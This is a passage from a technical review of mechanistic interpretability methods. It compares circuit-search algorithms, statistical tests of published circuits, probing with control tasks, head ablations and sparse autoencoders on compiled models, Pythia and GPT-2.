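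Conmy and colleagues used two compiled models. One reverses a sequence, and the other computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", turning "a x b x" into 0, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.5. They scored each search by how well it separated the circuit's edges from the rest over a range of thresholds, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The table gives ACDC's scores with two replacement values.

| Circuit | Answer key | Corrupted activations | Zeros |
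|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | found by hand | 0.982 | 0.906 |
| John-and-Mary | found by hand | 0.869 | 0.539 |
| Greater-than | found by hand | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| Fraction of "x" | compiled | 0.679 | perfect |
| Reverse | compiled | 0.200 | perfect |

The better replacement differed between the two groups. Replacing activations with zeros recovered both compiled circuits at any threshold but did little better than guessing on the John-and-Mary task. Most activations in a compiled model are already zero, so zero is probably a natural "off" value there, unlike in most trained models. Someone who tuned ACDC on compiled models would therefore have chosen the worse setting for GPT-2 small.

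Compiled models are also unusual in that most of their weights are zero and they have no superposition, where features share the same dimensions (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024). Their benchmark, InterpBench, is meant to keep the known circuit while making the rest of the model more like one that has learned from data. It contains 86 small transformers, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified version of the John-and-Mary circuit.

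The researchers assign each step of the known circuit to particular heads or MLPs in a new transformer, then train it with three objectives:

- It must give the right answers.
- When they swap in activations from another input at an assigned component, the output must change exactly as it would in the known circuit.
- When they do the same at an unassigned component, the output must not change.

Only the last objective is new. Without it, a model that should compute $3x + 2$ in one component can do part of the calculation elsewhere and still satisfy the first two objectives. This happened in experiments that omitted the last objective.

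The finished models have weights distributed much like those of ordinarily trained transformers, and running ACDC on them gives results closer to those on ordinary transformers than running it on compiled models does. But the models are still tiny, and each performs only one task. Zero ablation also gives weaker support for their circuits, because zeroing some components outside a circuit changes the output.

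### How the methods rank

The ranking of search methods depends on the test. Syed and colleagues scored methods against circuits found by hand, and EAP beat ACDC on two of three tasks. On 16 InterpBench models, whose circuits are known, plain EAP did poorly. ACDC and EAP-IG did best, with no significant difference between them. A version of subnetwork probing that uses gradient descent to learn which edges to keep was close behind. The original version, which selects whole components, was clearly worse than ACDC. Gupta and colleagues noticed that their InterpBench models had very small gradients, which may explain plain EAP's poor results.

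For language models, the broadest comparison is the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Aaron Mueller and colleagues released in 2025. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the version of EAP-IG described above has the best average score on the benchmark and that other attribution-based methods are competitive.

Their own results on Pythia look very different. They searched for circuits that copy a repeated sequence and compared the accuracy of ACDC and EAP-IG circuits that had the same number of edges.

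| Model | ACDC circuit | EAP-IG circuit of the same size |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 42% | 24% |
| Pythia-160M | 92% | 15% |
| Pythia-410M | 96% | 9% |
| Pythia-1B | 93% | 6% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 88% | 2% |

EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges to reach even half of the full model's accuracy. One possible reason is that keeping the top $k$ edges after scoring can leave some disconnected from the rest, so they carry nothing to the output. Hanna and colleagues selected edges greedily because this gave more faithful circuits than taking the highest-scoring edges. Two EAP-IG circuits can therefore differ even when they are built from the same scores.

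### Six published circuits under stricter tests

A search method can match a known circuit perfectly and still be wrong if that circuit is wrong. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) examined six circuits that other researchers had been using as known answers. It used statistical tests to check whether each circuit does the task as well as the full model, whether the model loses the ability without the circuit, and whether the circuit contains unnecessary edges. Each test assumes the circuit is ideal and rejects it only if the data contradict that assumption.

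**Equivalence.** If the circuit is as good as the model, each should outscore the other on about half of the prompts. With $s$ as the task score, $C$ as the circuit and $M$ as the model, the assumption is

$$\left| P\big(s(C) > s(M)\big) - \tfrac{1}{2} \right| < 0.1.$$

This test is demanding and ignores the size of the difference, so a circuit that scored slightly below the model on every prompt would fail.

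The **independence** test checks whether the model without the circuit still contains information about the task. If it doesn't, its score on a prompt should be statistically unrelated to the full model's score on the same prompt. The researchers measured the relationship between the two sets of scores, including nonlinear relationships, and compared it with the relationship after shuffling the scores.

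**Minimality.** Every edge should matter. The effect of removing edge $e$ is the average change in score,

$$\delta(e, C) = \mathbb{E}\,\big| s(C) - s(C_{-e}) \big|.$$

To decide how large an effect removing an edge must have, they added random paths to the circuit, removed an edge from each path and recorded the change. These added edges are presumably useless, so a circuit fails if any of its own edges is not clearly more important than the added ones.

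| Circuit | Host model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | compiled by Tracr | pass | pass | pass |
| Fraction of "x" | compiled by Tracr | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | 2 layers, attention only, trained on web text | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | 4 layers, attention only, trained on text and Python code | fail | fail | pass |
| John-and-Mary (indirect-object identification) | GPT-2 small, 12 layers | fail | fail | fail |
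| Greater-than | GPT-2 small, 12 layers | fail | fail | fail |

Some of these passes are less informative than others. Shi and colleagues did not run the equivalence test on the compiled circuits, which pass by construction because they perform identically to their models. The induction circuit passes independence because the test found no relationship, but the researchers did not measure how often the test would miss a real one. The docstring circuit's pass on minimality is doubtful. The main text reports it, but according to an appendix, only the induction and compiled circuits passed, and fewer than half of the docstring circuit's edges stood out from the random ones.

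Most of the circuits that failed the equivalence test failed by a wide margin. The induction circuit outscored its model on 3% of inputs, the greater-than circuit on 7%, the docstring circuit on 10% and the John-and-Mary circuit on 24%.

We can't attribute the decline down the table to language, because several other things change as well. The models get larger, the compiled ones had no training, and the two small trained ones have no MLPs. The methods also differ. The induction circuit was found using ACDC with zero ablation and was tested with zero ablation too. The induction and docstring models also learned from natural text, which makes them language models in the sense used here, and one of them passed two of the tests. None of the six is an algorithmic model that learned its task from examples, like the addition and bracket models. The study therefore shows that compiled circuits are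 clean, which we already knew, and that published circuits in GPT-2 small are not.

The failing circuits were still much better than chance. The two GPT-2 circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. Removing any of the four circuits found in trained models also did more damage than removing the same number of edges from outside the circuit.

For both GPT-2 circuits, corrupting the circuit alone hurt performance more than corrupting the entire model, which casts doubt on the damage measure. The effect disappeared with zero ablation. Unlike corrupting the entire model, corrupting only the circuit mixes activations from two sentences, which may conflict.

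### Different circuits for the same computation

Even a faithful circuit may be one of many. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the task fixed and changed only how common the words were. Each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten distracting words and then the first five again, and the model should continue with the target. All the words in a prompt come from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common, or from a control set that follows natural frequencies. The corrupted prompt replaces the repeated words with random ones. They ran ACDC three times for each combination of five Pythia models and five sets of words, which produced 75 circuits.

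Circuits for different bands had different edges. Overlap is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. In every model, overlap was slightly higher within a band than between bands (for example, 0.795 against 0.763 in Pythia-70m, and 0.385 against 0.366 in Pythia-1.4B). In the four larger models, circuits for rare words were also bigger. Someone comparing only the diagrams could have concluded that Pythia copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

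Tests of what the circuits do, however, suggested that the edges found for only one band were not specialised for it. When the researchers added these edges to those common to all five sets of words, the average gain on the other sets was 81% as large as the gain on the edges' own band in Pythia-70m, and 97% as large in Pythia-1.4B. In the four larger models, edges that appeared for at least three of the five sets were enough to recover almost all of the full circuits' accuracy. Swapping internal activations between prompts from different bands also worked as well as swapping them within a band.

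Most of the variation came from the search. Only 21–27% of edges in Pythia-1.4B appeared in all three runs on the same band, yet a circuit from one run performed equally well on another run's data. This is consistent with how ACDC prunes redundant routes, since a small change in the prompts can affect which route it deletes.

These tests might never detect a real difference, so the researchers checked them on ten small four-layer transformers trained on an artificial task with two exact rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determined whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or look up the answer in a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules, and in six of those, direct ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and the table on MLPs. In these six models, ACDC's circuits for the two rules overlapped by only 0.211, and the edges specific to one rule gave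 no benefit on the other. The method can therefore distinguish two mechanisms when they are as separate as these.

This control also allows a rare comparison between algorithmic models and language models. Repeated searches for the same rule overlapped by 0.789 in the small algorithmic models, almost the same as the 0.795 in Pythia-70m. The overlap was much lower in larger Pythia models. Instability therefore seems to depend more on the number of available routes than on natural language, although the copying prompts and the artificial task are different tests.

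Pythia-70m was a borderline case throughout because it does the task poorly. It predicted the right word on 30% of prompts with rare words and 67% with the most common ones, while every larger model reached at least 92.9%. Its circuits for rare words were smaller, and swapping activations made the output follow the new prompt only 47% of the time, compared with at least 94% in the other models. That 47% roughly matches the model's accuracy, so the swap was probably working as well as it could. The frequency bands plausibly share a mechanism in Pythia-70m too, but the evidence is weaker than for the other models.

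A second task, subject-verb agreement, gave similar results in all five models. Neither task rules out finer differences, because the search keeps or removes each edge for all positions in the prompt at once, and two bands could use the same edge at different positions.

The study also found that a common way of scoring circuits greatly inflates the scores. Many researchers keep all the outgoing connections of any component in the circuit, including connections the search rejected. When Bayat Makou and colleagues scored the shared edges this way, accuracy rose by 22 percentage points in Pythia-70m and 85 points in Pythia-1.4B. Faithfulness scores for an algorithmic model and a language model are therefore comparable only if both studies used the same rule for which connections to keep.

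### Failed searches and missing circuits

When a search returns a large or unfaithful circuit, the model may have no compact circuit for the task, or the search may have missed one. Several of the results above are clearly failures of search. ACDC did worse than guessing on the compiled reversal model, whose circuit was known. The small circuits that EAP-IG found in Pythia could barely copy, but ACDC found circuits of the same size that could. About half of the edges in the greater-than circuit, and about 20% of those in the John-and-Mary circuit, could be removed with no loss of faithfulness. These two circuits failed the minimality test because smaller circuits exist, which is evidence that GPT-2 small does have compact circuits for these tasks.

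Showing that no compact circuit exists is much harder. Finding a faithful circuit of 100 edges proves that 100 are enough, but a failed search for a smaller circuit shows only that the method used did not find one. The addition model has only 12 edges, so a computer could test all 4,096 possible subgraphs to settle the question. The bracket model's 54 edges allow about $1.8 \times 10^{16}$ subgraphs, and for Pythia-70m the number has 399 digits. Even a complete search might not single out one circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that Méloux and colleagues listed every possible circuit in small networks trained on logical functions and found many that made no errors.

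The results also depend on the task. In Pythia-70m, ACDC kept about 31% of all edges for copying, or roughly 410, but an average of 30 for subject–verb agreement. The agreement task is a choice between "is" and "are", while copying requires picking the right word from the whole vocabulary. The researchers also chose a separate threshold for each task, and moving to the next threshold for copying changed the circuit's size by a factor of two or three, so 31% is a rough figure. Still, the agreement result shows that this model can have a compact circuit for at least one linguistic task. Copying may need a large circuit, or Pythia-70m may have learned it too poorly to have a clean one.

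When a search returns a large circuit, a useful check is to run the same search, with the same replacement values and scoring, on a model of similar depth whose circuit is known. For Pythia-70m, InterpBench's John-and-Mary model is a candidate because both have six layers. If the search fails on the InterpBench model, its failure on Pythia-70m is little evidence about Pythia. The comparison is still imperfect if the search succeeds, because the InterpBench model has a width of 64 instead of 512 and performs only this task.

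## Probing for what a model represents and what it uses

Ablation and circuit-finding show which components a model needs, but not what information they carry. Probing addresses that question. A researcher trains the probe on activations recorded at one layer and position over many inputs, while the model itself stays frozen. A linear probe computes

$$\hat{y} = \operatorname{softmax}(Wh + c),$$

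where $h$ is the recorded activation, and the probe learns the matrix $W$ and the vector $c$. The output is a probability for each possible label, such as noun or verb. When the property is a number, the probe is a linear regression instead, and the usual score is $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.

A high probe score shows that a simple classifier can extract a property from the activations. It doesn't show that the model uses the property, or even that the model, rather than the classifier, computed it.

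### Probes that learn the task themselves

Most words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a part-of-speech probe that can identify the word can memorise its label, even if the model never represents parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this memorisation. They randomly assigned one of the 45 part-of-speech tags to each word in the vocabulary and kept it fixed, so "dog" might get tag 17 in every sentence. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them. The selectivity of a probe is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

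They tested several probes on ELMo, an older language model that is not a transformer.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes were about equally accurate on the real task, but the large MLP did almost as well on meaningless labels, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about what ELMo represents. Considering selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

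A probing experiment's control has to account for the specific shortcut a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict whether patching in a hidden state from the model's written reasoning would succeed. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 of their main probes outperformed this control.

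Control tasks, which test a probe on random labels, can also mislead. The method in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, which made it look like the least selective probe, although a different test in the same paper had suggested the opposite. *Probing via Prompting* questions the assumption that accuracy on random labels depends only on the probe, not the activations.

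Probes are more likely to memorise their labels in small algorithmic models. The modular addition model has fewer tokens than dimensions, so even a linear probe on its embeddings may be able to fit an arbitrary label for every token. Pythia-70m has roughly 100 times as many tokens as dimensions, which makes this much harder. Probe accuracies from the two models are therefore not comparable without a control.

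### Where the labels come from

Algorithmic models are much easier to probe than language models because researchers can work out what to probe for from the task's rule. For example, a model could compute $(a^2 - b^2) \bmod 113$ by squaring both numbers and subtracting, or by computing $(a+b)(a-b)$. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, trained a one-layer transformer on this task and probed for the intermediate values of both methods. Linear probes recovered $a^2$ and $-b^2$ with 100% accuracy, and $a+b$ and $a-b$ with 0%, which suggests that the model squares first.

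Nobody has a formula like this for English, so researchers have to guess which features the model represents and label the data accordingly. For example, they might guess that a model tracks whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. But in "The key is", the subject is also the noun nearest the verb, so a probe trained on such sentences could be detecting whether the nearest noun is singular or plural. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the subject is plural and the nearest noun is singular, which separates the two features, but the subject is still the first noun. Researchers need different test sentences for each correlated feature, and they can rule out only the features they think of.

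Even with a sensible label, a probe may measure something irrelevant to the model's behaviour. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) compared how well probes recovered sentence structure from language models with how well those models did on grammar tests. Probe accuracy did not predict performance even on subject–verb agreement, which should depend on sentence structure. Some probes for non-syntactic properties did predict grammar scores.

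*Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) probed Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 for relations between words. Probe accuracy rose in that order. Antonyms were the easiest relation to detect in every model, and synonyms were the hardest. This could reflect how the models store meaning or how easily a probe can identify the relation from other features of the word pairs, and probe accuracy alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

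### Decodable quantities that the output does not read

Knowing the right variables does not solve the problem of use. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained three ten-layer transformers from different seeds to extract one digit of a number. The input gives a number $N$, a base $B$ and a digit position $D$, and the answer is

$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B.$$

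For 347 in base 10 at position 1 (counting from 0 on the right), the formula divides 347 by 10, rounds 34.7 down to 34, and takes the remainder when 34 is divided by 10, which is 4. The models averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of numbers and bases held out from training.

The researchers then probed for each step of the formula. As a baseline, they tried to predict each quantity by linear regression directly from $N$, $B$ and $D$.

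| Quantity | Value in the example | Best probe $R^2$ | $R^2$ from raw inputs | Where the probe did best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $B^D$ | 10 | 1.00 | 0.25 | position of $D$, layer 0 |
| $N/B^D$ | 34.7 | 0.96 | 0.50 | position of $D$, layer 2 |
| $\lfloor N/B^D \rfloor$ | 34 | 0.96 | 0.50 | position of $D$, layer 2 |
| The answer | 4 | 0.94 | 0.33 | output, layer 9 |

This looks like the textbook algorithm running in order, computing the power, then the quotient, then the answer. But probes also recovered the intermediate quantities fairly well from untrained networks with random weights, in some cases nearly as well as after training. Some of the information was therefore available before training.

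If the model follows the formula, the output positions should read the quotient from the position of $D$, where it is easiest to decode. Darade and Thorat first blocked the output positions from attending to $D$. Blocking every layer cut accuracy to 32.06%, so the model needs this attention to answer accurately. Blocking only layers 0 to 2 cut accuracy to 55.85%, while blocking only layers 4 to 9 left it at 99.75%, so the reads that accuracy depends on happen in the early layers.

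They then tested what information the route carries by replacing what the output positions read from $D$ with what those positions would have read on another input. Suppose the other input is 581 in base 10 at position 1, where the quotient is 58 and the answer is 8. If the output positions were reading the quotient, the model should answer 8 instead of 4. When the other input differed only in $N$ or only in $B$, the models always kept their original answer. When it differed only in $D$, the models switched to the other input's answer 99.84% of the time. The output positions were therefore reading which digit to report, not the quotient.

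A circuit search led to the same conclusion. It kept 28.33% of the candidate stream relations (pairs of token positions between which attention can carry information), and the circuits still averaged 93.40% accuracy. Information about $N$, $B$ and $D$ took mostly separate routes and was combined only at the output. Of the 18 relations that appeared in at least one of the three seeds' circuits, 17 appeared in all three.

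The models may still compute the quotient at the output positions, because Darade and Thorat did not work out how those positions combine the three inputs. But the probes indicated the wrong location for it, even though the models were nearly perfect at a task with a known formula. Researchers probing Pythia-70m have neither a nearly perfect model nor a known formula.

### Finding the weights that compute a variable

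Lepori and colleagues designed circuit probing to find computations and not just information. It works on one attention block or MLP at a time:

1. Choose a variable, such as $a^2$ or the number of the subject.
2. Freeze the model and learn a mask that switches individual neurons in the block on or off.
3. Train the mask so that the block's outputs point in similar directions when the variable has the same value and in different directions when it doesn't.
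4. Test whether the outputs reveal the variable on new inputs, using a classifier that has seen only one example of each value.
5. Switch off the neurons that the mask kept, and measure the damage to the full model.

If $C$ is the block, $\theta$ its weights and $m$ the mask, the method minimises

$$L(C_{\theta \odot m}) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert,$$

where $L$ measures how badly the outputs group by the variable, and the second term penalises large circuits. An ordinary probe learns new weights of its own, while the mask can only select from weights the model already has.

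Linear probing and circuit probing gave different results on the task $(a^2 + b) \bmod 113$, which does not require computing $b^2$. A linear probe recovered $b^2$ with 100% accuracy, because the activations identify $b$ and $b^2$ depends only on $b$. Circuit probing scored 54.9%. Chance is 50% because pairs of numbers such as 2 and 111 have the same square modulo 113, so a classifier that can identify only the number in its training examples gets half of the cases right. Linear probes also recovered $a^2$ almost from the start of training, whereas the circuit probing score rose gradually and passed 90% before the model began to generalise rapidly.

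Ablation gave less clear results. In the $a^2 - b^2$ model, removing the circuit for $a^2$ cut accuracy from 100% to 0.8%. But that circuit contained 53.3% of the parameters, and removing so much of a block could do a lot of damage whatever those parameters compute. In the $a^2 + b$ model, removing the supposed circuit for $b^2$ also destroyed performance, even though the task doesn't need $b^2$. Damage from ablation is therefore informative only if the circuit has first passed the test in step 4.

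A model trained on two tasks gave better evidence. Both tasks used $a$, the first also used $b$, and the second also used $c$. Removing the circuit for $a$ reduced accuracy to about 4% on both tasks. Removing the circuit for $b$ left accuracy at 3.2% on the first task and 28.1% on the second. Removing the circuit for $c$ left it at 48% on the first and 4.8% on the second.

In GPT-2 small, the researchers looked for circuits that track whether a noun is singular or plural. They tested agreement with verbs ("the keys to the cabinet are") and with reflexive pronouns ("the consultants injured themselves"), using sentences with a distracting noun. The clearest result for both came from the attention block in layer 6. Removing either circuit there made the model much worse at choosing the right form, including in sentences with two distractors, while removing random sets of neurons of the same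 size did not make it worse. The two circuits overlapped little, although they were in the same block. Linear probes could not have located these circuits, because the probes recovered the noun's number near-perfectly from early layers onwards.

Circuit probing worked less well in GPT-2 medium. It found a circuit for reflexive pronouns in layer 7 but none for verbs, perhaps because several blocks can do the same job. Lepori and colleagues warn that the method can give evidence that a model computes something, but can't yet give evidence that it doesn't.

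### Heads with the right attention pattern

An attention pattern seems easier to interpret than a probe because it directly shows which tokens a head attends to. GPT-2 small has four heads that consistently attend from verbs to their subjects. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) forced all four to attend only to a distractor, such as "bed" in "The flower by the bed is". They then tested whether the model would give "made" a higher probability than "blooming".

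Redirecting the subject heads mostly didn't change which noun the model treated as the subject. On a scale where 1 means the model treats the flower as the subject and 0 means it treats the bed as the subject, the average over 46 such sentences fell only from 0.94 to 0.72. Redirecting four random heads had a larger effect in 12.32% of simulations, which is too many to conclude that the subject heads are special. On a second measure, based on the whole next-word distribution, the figure was 3.46%, just under the usual 5% threshold.

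In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) selected heads by their response to synthetic sequences. Each sequence of random tokens contains A and then B, and ends with a second A. A head that copies should attend from the last A to the earlier B. Xu defines "selectivity" as the head's attention to B divided by the attention B would receive if attention were spread evenly, which differs from Hewitt and Liang's use of the term. In a sequence of 256 tokens, a selectivity of 50 means that about 20% of the attention goes to B.

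Only three or four heads passed this threshold in each of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, language models with about a billion active parameters. Removing them almost eliminated copying of the random tokens. In Pythia 1B, accuracy fell from 4.05% to 0.25%. The test is fragile because accuracy started so low, and removing random heads as a control gave erratic results. In a related check on Pythia 1B, removing one random set of heads raised accuracy to 36.05%, while removing eight other random sets gave an average of 8.02%.

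The approach worked less well on more complex tasks. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026), Xu chose the five heads in each model whose attention best matched the pattern expected for a task, then replaced their outputs with averages. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the average for ten random sets of heads from the same layers in brackets.

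| Task | Heads attend to | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John-and-Mary | the correct name | +7 (+2.7) | −17 (−9.6) | −18 (−0.5) |
| John-and-Mary | the repeated name | −33 (−4.4) | −32 (−6.6) | +1 (−10.6) |
| Greater-than | the starting year | −69 (0.0) | −1 (0.0) | −5 (0.0) |
| Next in a sequence | the latest item | −38 (−21.0) | −81 (−57.5) | −2 (−21.3) |

Heads with the same pattern were essential in one model and irrelevant in another. The −81 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because all five heads were in the first layer, where removing any five heads did great damage.

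In a fourth task, the model is given "Anna lives in Paris. Tom lives in Rome. Anna lives in" and should continue with "Paris". The five heads in Pythia 1B that attended most to the correct city hurt performance, and removing them raised accuracy from 49.0% to 86.4%. Four of them were mainly attention sinks, and they attended to the wrong city almost as much as to the right one. When sinks were excluded from the selection, removing the selected heads lowered accuracy by 16.2 points. Excluding sinks failed in OLMo, where some of the sinks were heads that the task needed.

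Some of the apparently irrelevant heads may matter. In Pythia 1B, removing the heads that attend to the correct name raised accuracy by 7 points, and removing those that attend to the repeated name lowered it by 33. Removing both sets lowered it by 53 points, about twice the 26-point drop that the separate effects add up to, so each set probably compensates when the other is removed. Measuring only accuracy can also miss an effect. In OLMoE, removing the repeated-name heads barely changed accuracy but cut the correct name's lead from 3.95 logits to 0.95.

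Wen and colleagues showed that a bracket model can solve its task without the expected attention pattern. Xu found that a head can also have the expected pattern without helping on the task. Xu's results come from one trained copy of each model, so we don't know how much they would change with another seed.

### Semantic roles in Pythia-70m

The closest test on Pythia-70m combines probing with ablation. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (Griffiths and Musolesi, 2026) studied whether models represent who did what to whom. Given "The dog took a long walk in the park" and the question "Who took a walk?", the model must mark "the dog". The score, F1, measures the overlap between the marked words and the right answer.

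They first trained their own language models, one of which matches Pythia-70m in number of layers, number of heads and width. With its transformer layers frozen, this model scored 43.6%, compared with 25.5% for an untrained network and 63.8% when they trained every weight on the task. Training on text had therefore added useful information. But they still trained the frozen version's word embeddings on the task, so 43.6% overstates the score a pure probe would get. Probes on completely unchanged models scored between 10% and 26%, depending on the model and layer.

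Griffiths and Musolesi then looked for neurons whose activity distinguished the agent, the one who performs the action, and removed them. In their two smallest models, the score on questions about agents fell by 2.9 and 1.9 points. In the two larger ones, it rose by 1.9 and 14.4 points. Each figure comes from a single run, but they found the same trend over five runs each in Pythia-70M, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M: removing the neurons hurt performance at small sizes and stopped hurting it as the models grew. Controls with random neurons confirmed that the effect was specific to the agent neurons. They also analysed whole components and found that the work was concentrated in fewer of them in small models and more spread out in larger ones.

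The neurons that looked relevant in Pythia-70m apparently did matter. But the researchers fine-tuned each model on the question task after removing the neurons, so the result is evidence that those neurons help Pythia-70m learn the task. It doesn't show that the model uses them to predict ordinary text. A test closer to Darade and Thorat's would swap the activations of these neurons between two sentences with different agents, without fine-tuning, and check whether the predicted next word changes to match.

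## Sparse autoencoders and steering vectors on a bracket model and Pythia-70m

Unlike a probe, which can only find variables that a researcher has thought to label, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of directions without labels. The researcher then works out what each direction represents.

The motivation for SAEs is superposition, the idea that a model stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. Pythia-70m's residual stream has 512 dimensions, but the model may track thousands of properties of text. If only a few of these properties are active on any one token, an SAE might be able to separate them.

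### How an SAE works

An encoder turns an activation $x$ into a longer list of numbers $z$, most of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

$$z = \operatorname{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_j z_j d_j + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry in the list is a latent, where $z_j$ is how strongly latent $j$ fires and $d_j$ is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Training minimises

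$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1\big].$$

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second, the sparsity penalty, adds up how strongly the latents fire, so a larger $\lambda$ pushes more of them to zero. Researchers usually fix the length of every $d_j$ at 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by making $z_j$ smaller and $d_j$ longer. Another common design, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest latents.

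The usual measure of reconstruction is explained variance,

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \mathbb{E}[x] \rVert^2}.$$

Explained variance is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average activation. If the activations have a variance of 100, a mean squared error of 10 gives an explained variance of 0.9, and an error of 300 gives −2, which means the SAE does worse than guessing the average.

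An SAE can reach high explained variance without finding most of the true directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types of SAE they tested reached an explained variance of 0.71. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

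### The same measurements on two kinds of model

In May 2026, McCann published a comparison of the bracket model with nine seeds of Pythia-70m, using SAEs and several other methods. The paper mistakenly describes Pythia-70m as 5 times larger than the bracket model, when it is about 670 times larger.

McCann worked out roughly how the bracket model tracks depth and validity. One head in the first layer spreads its attention evenly and averages openings minus closings. After "([()", the average is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5. The MLP multiplies this by the number of tokens so far, 4, to get a depth of 2. Another head finds the type of bracket that each closing bracket should match, and the MLP flags any mismatch. A head in the second layer averages these flags, so any value above zero means the string has already broken a rule.

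McCann trained two groups of five bracket models. In the first group, four models reused the fifth's trained embedding and output matrices and kept them frozen, so only the layers in between could differ. In the second group, each model started from its own random weights. The Pythia seeds share no weights either, so the second group is the fairer comparison.

The models with shared matrices gave nearly identical outputs, but the importance of their components differed from model to model. McCann used the ablation effects of one model's eight heads and two MLPs to predict the effects in each of the others. The correlations were only 0.52 to 0.69, even after a search for the best alignment of the two models' heads, neurons and residual streams.

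### Why integrated gradients could hardly fail

McCann first tested whether attribution patching could predict the damage from mean ablation. The correlation between predicted and measured damage ranged from −0.63 to 0.59 across the five bracket models and was negative in three. In Pythia-70m it was 0.05. With integrated gradients, which averages many slopes, the correlation was above 0.999 in every bracket model and 0.98 in Pythia-70m.

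The table shows the Pythia results as increases in loss, measured in nats, from an intact loss of 3.13.

| Layer removed | Measured | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.04 | 0.15 | 5.87 |
| 1 | 6.02 | 0.03 | 5.97 |
| 2 | 5.10 | 0.01 | 5.01 |
| 3 | 5.37 | 0.12 | 5.27 |
| 4 | 5.56 | 0.06 | 5.31 |
| 5 | 5.52 | 0.37 | 5.36 |

The correlation of 0.05 is weak evidence because there are only six layers and the damage varies little between them. Leaving out layer 5 raises the correlation to 0.38. The sizes of the attribution patching estimates are better evidence, because every estimate is at least 14 times too small.

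The success of integrated gradients is close to guaranteed. Let $a$ be a component's normal output, $\bar{a}$ its average, and $L(\cdot)$ the loss when the component outputs the value in brackets. By the fundamental theorem of calculus,

$$L(a) - L(\bar{a}) = \int_0^1 (a - \bar{a})^\top \nabla L\big(\bar{a} + t(a - \bar{a})\big)\, dt.$$

Integrated gradients calculates the right-hand side. The left-hand side is the effect of mean ablation with the sign reversed. The two can differ only by the error from approximating the integral, which McCann did with 32 points. As McCann acknowledges, the near-perfect correlations in the bracket models therefore show that the calculation works but don't test any explanation of the model.

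McCann recommends integrated gradients as the default for fully trained models. But this version handles one component at a time and needs 32 gradient calculations for each, while ablating a component takes a single run. EAP-IG, the version used to find circuits, saves time by scoring all edges together, but it loses this guarantee for individual edges.

McCann attributes the failure of attribution patching to small, noisy gradients near the end of training. This explanation is plausible for the bracket models, which are almost always right, so the loss is nearly flat around their normal activations. It is less convincing for Pythia-70m, which still has a loss of 3.13 nats. Removing a whole layer of Pythia-70m nearly triples the loss, and attribution patching's linear estimate may not work for such a large change. Attribution patching could still be useful for single edges, where the changes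 are smaller.

### Moving an SAE from one seed to another

McCann then trained an SAE on one seed and applied it to another seed's activations on the same inputs. If both models represented the same features with the same directions, the SAE should work about equally well on both. Instead, explained variance was negative at every point inside the bracket models and from the output of layer 2 onwards in Pythia-70m.

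Two seeds can represent the same features along different directions. The residual stream has no built-in coordinates, so one seed might use one direction for depth and another for validity, while a second seed uses the same two directions rotated by 45 degrees. An SAE trained on the first seed would not identify these features correctly in the second, but a single rotation would correct this.

Orthogonal Procrustes alignment finds the best such rotation. Let $A_0$ and $A_N$ hold the two seeds' activations, with one row per token, after subtracting each seed's average. The method chooses

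$$R = \underset{O^\top O = I}{\arg\min}\; \lVert A_N O - A_0 \rVert_F,$$

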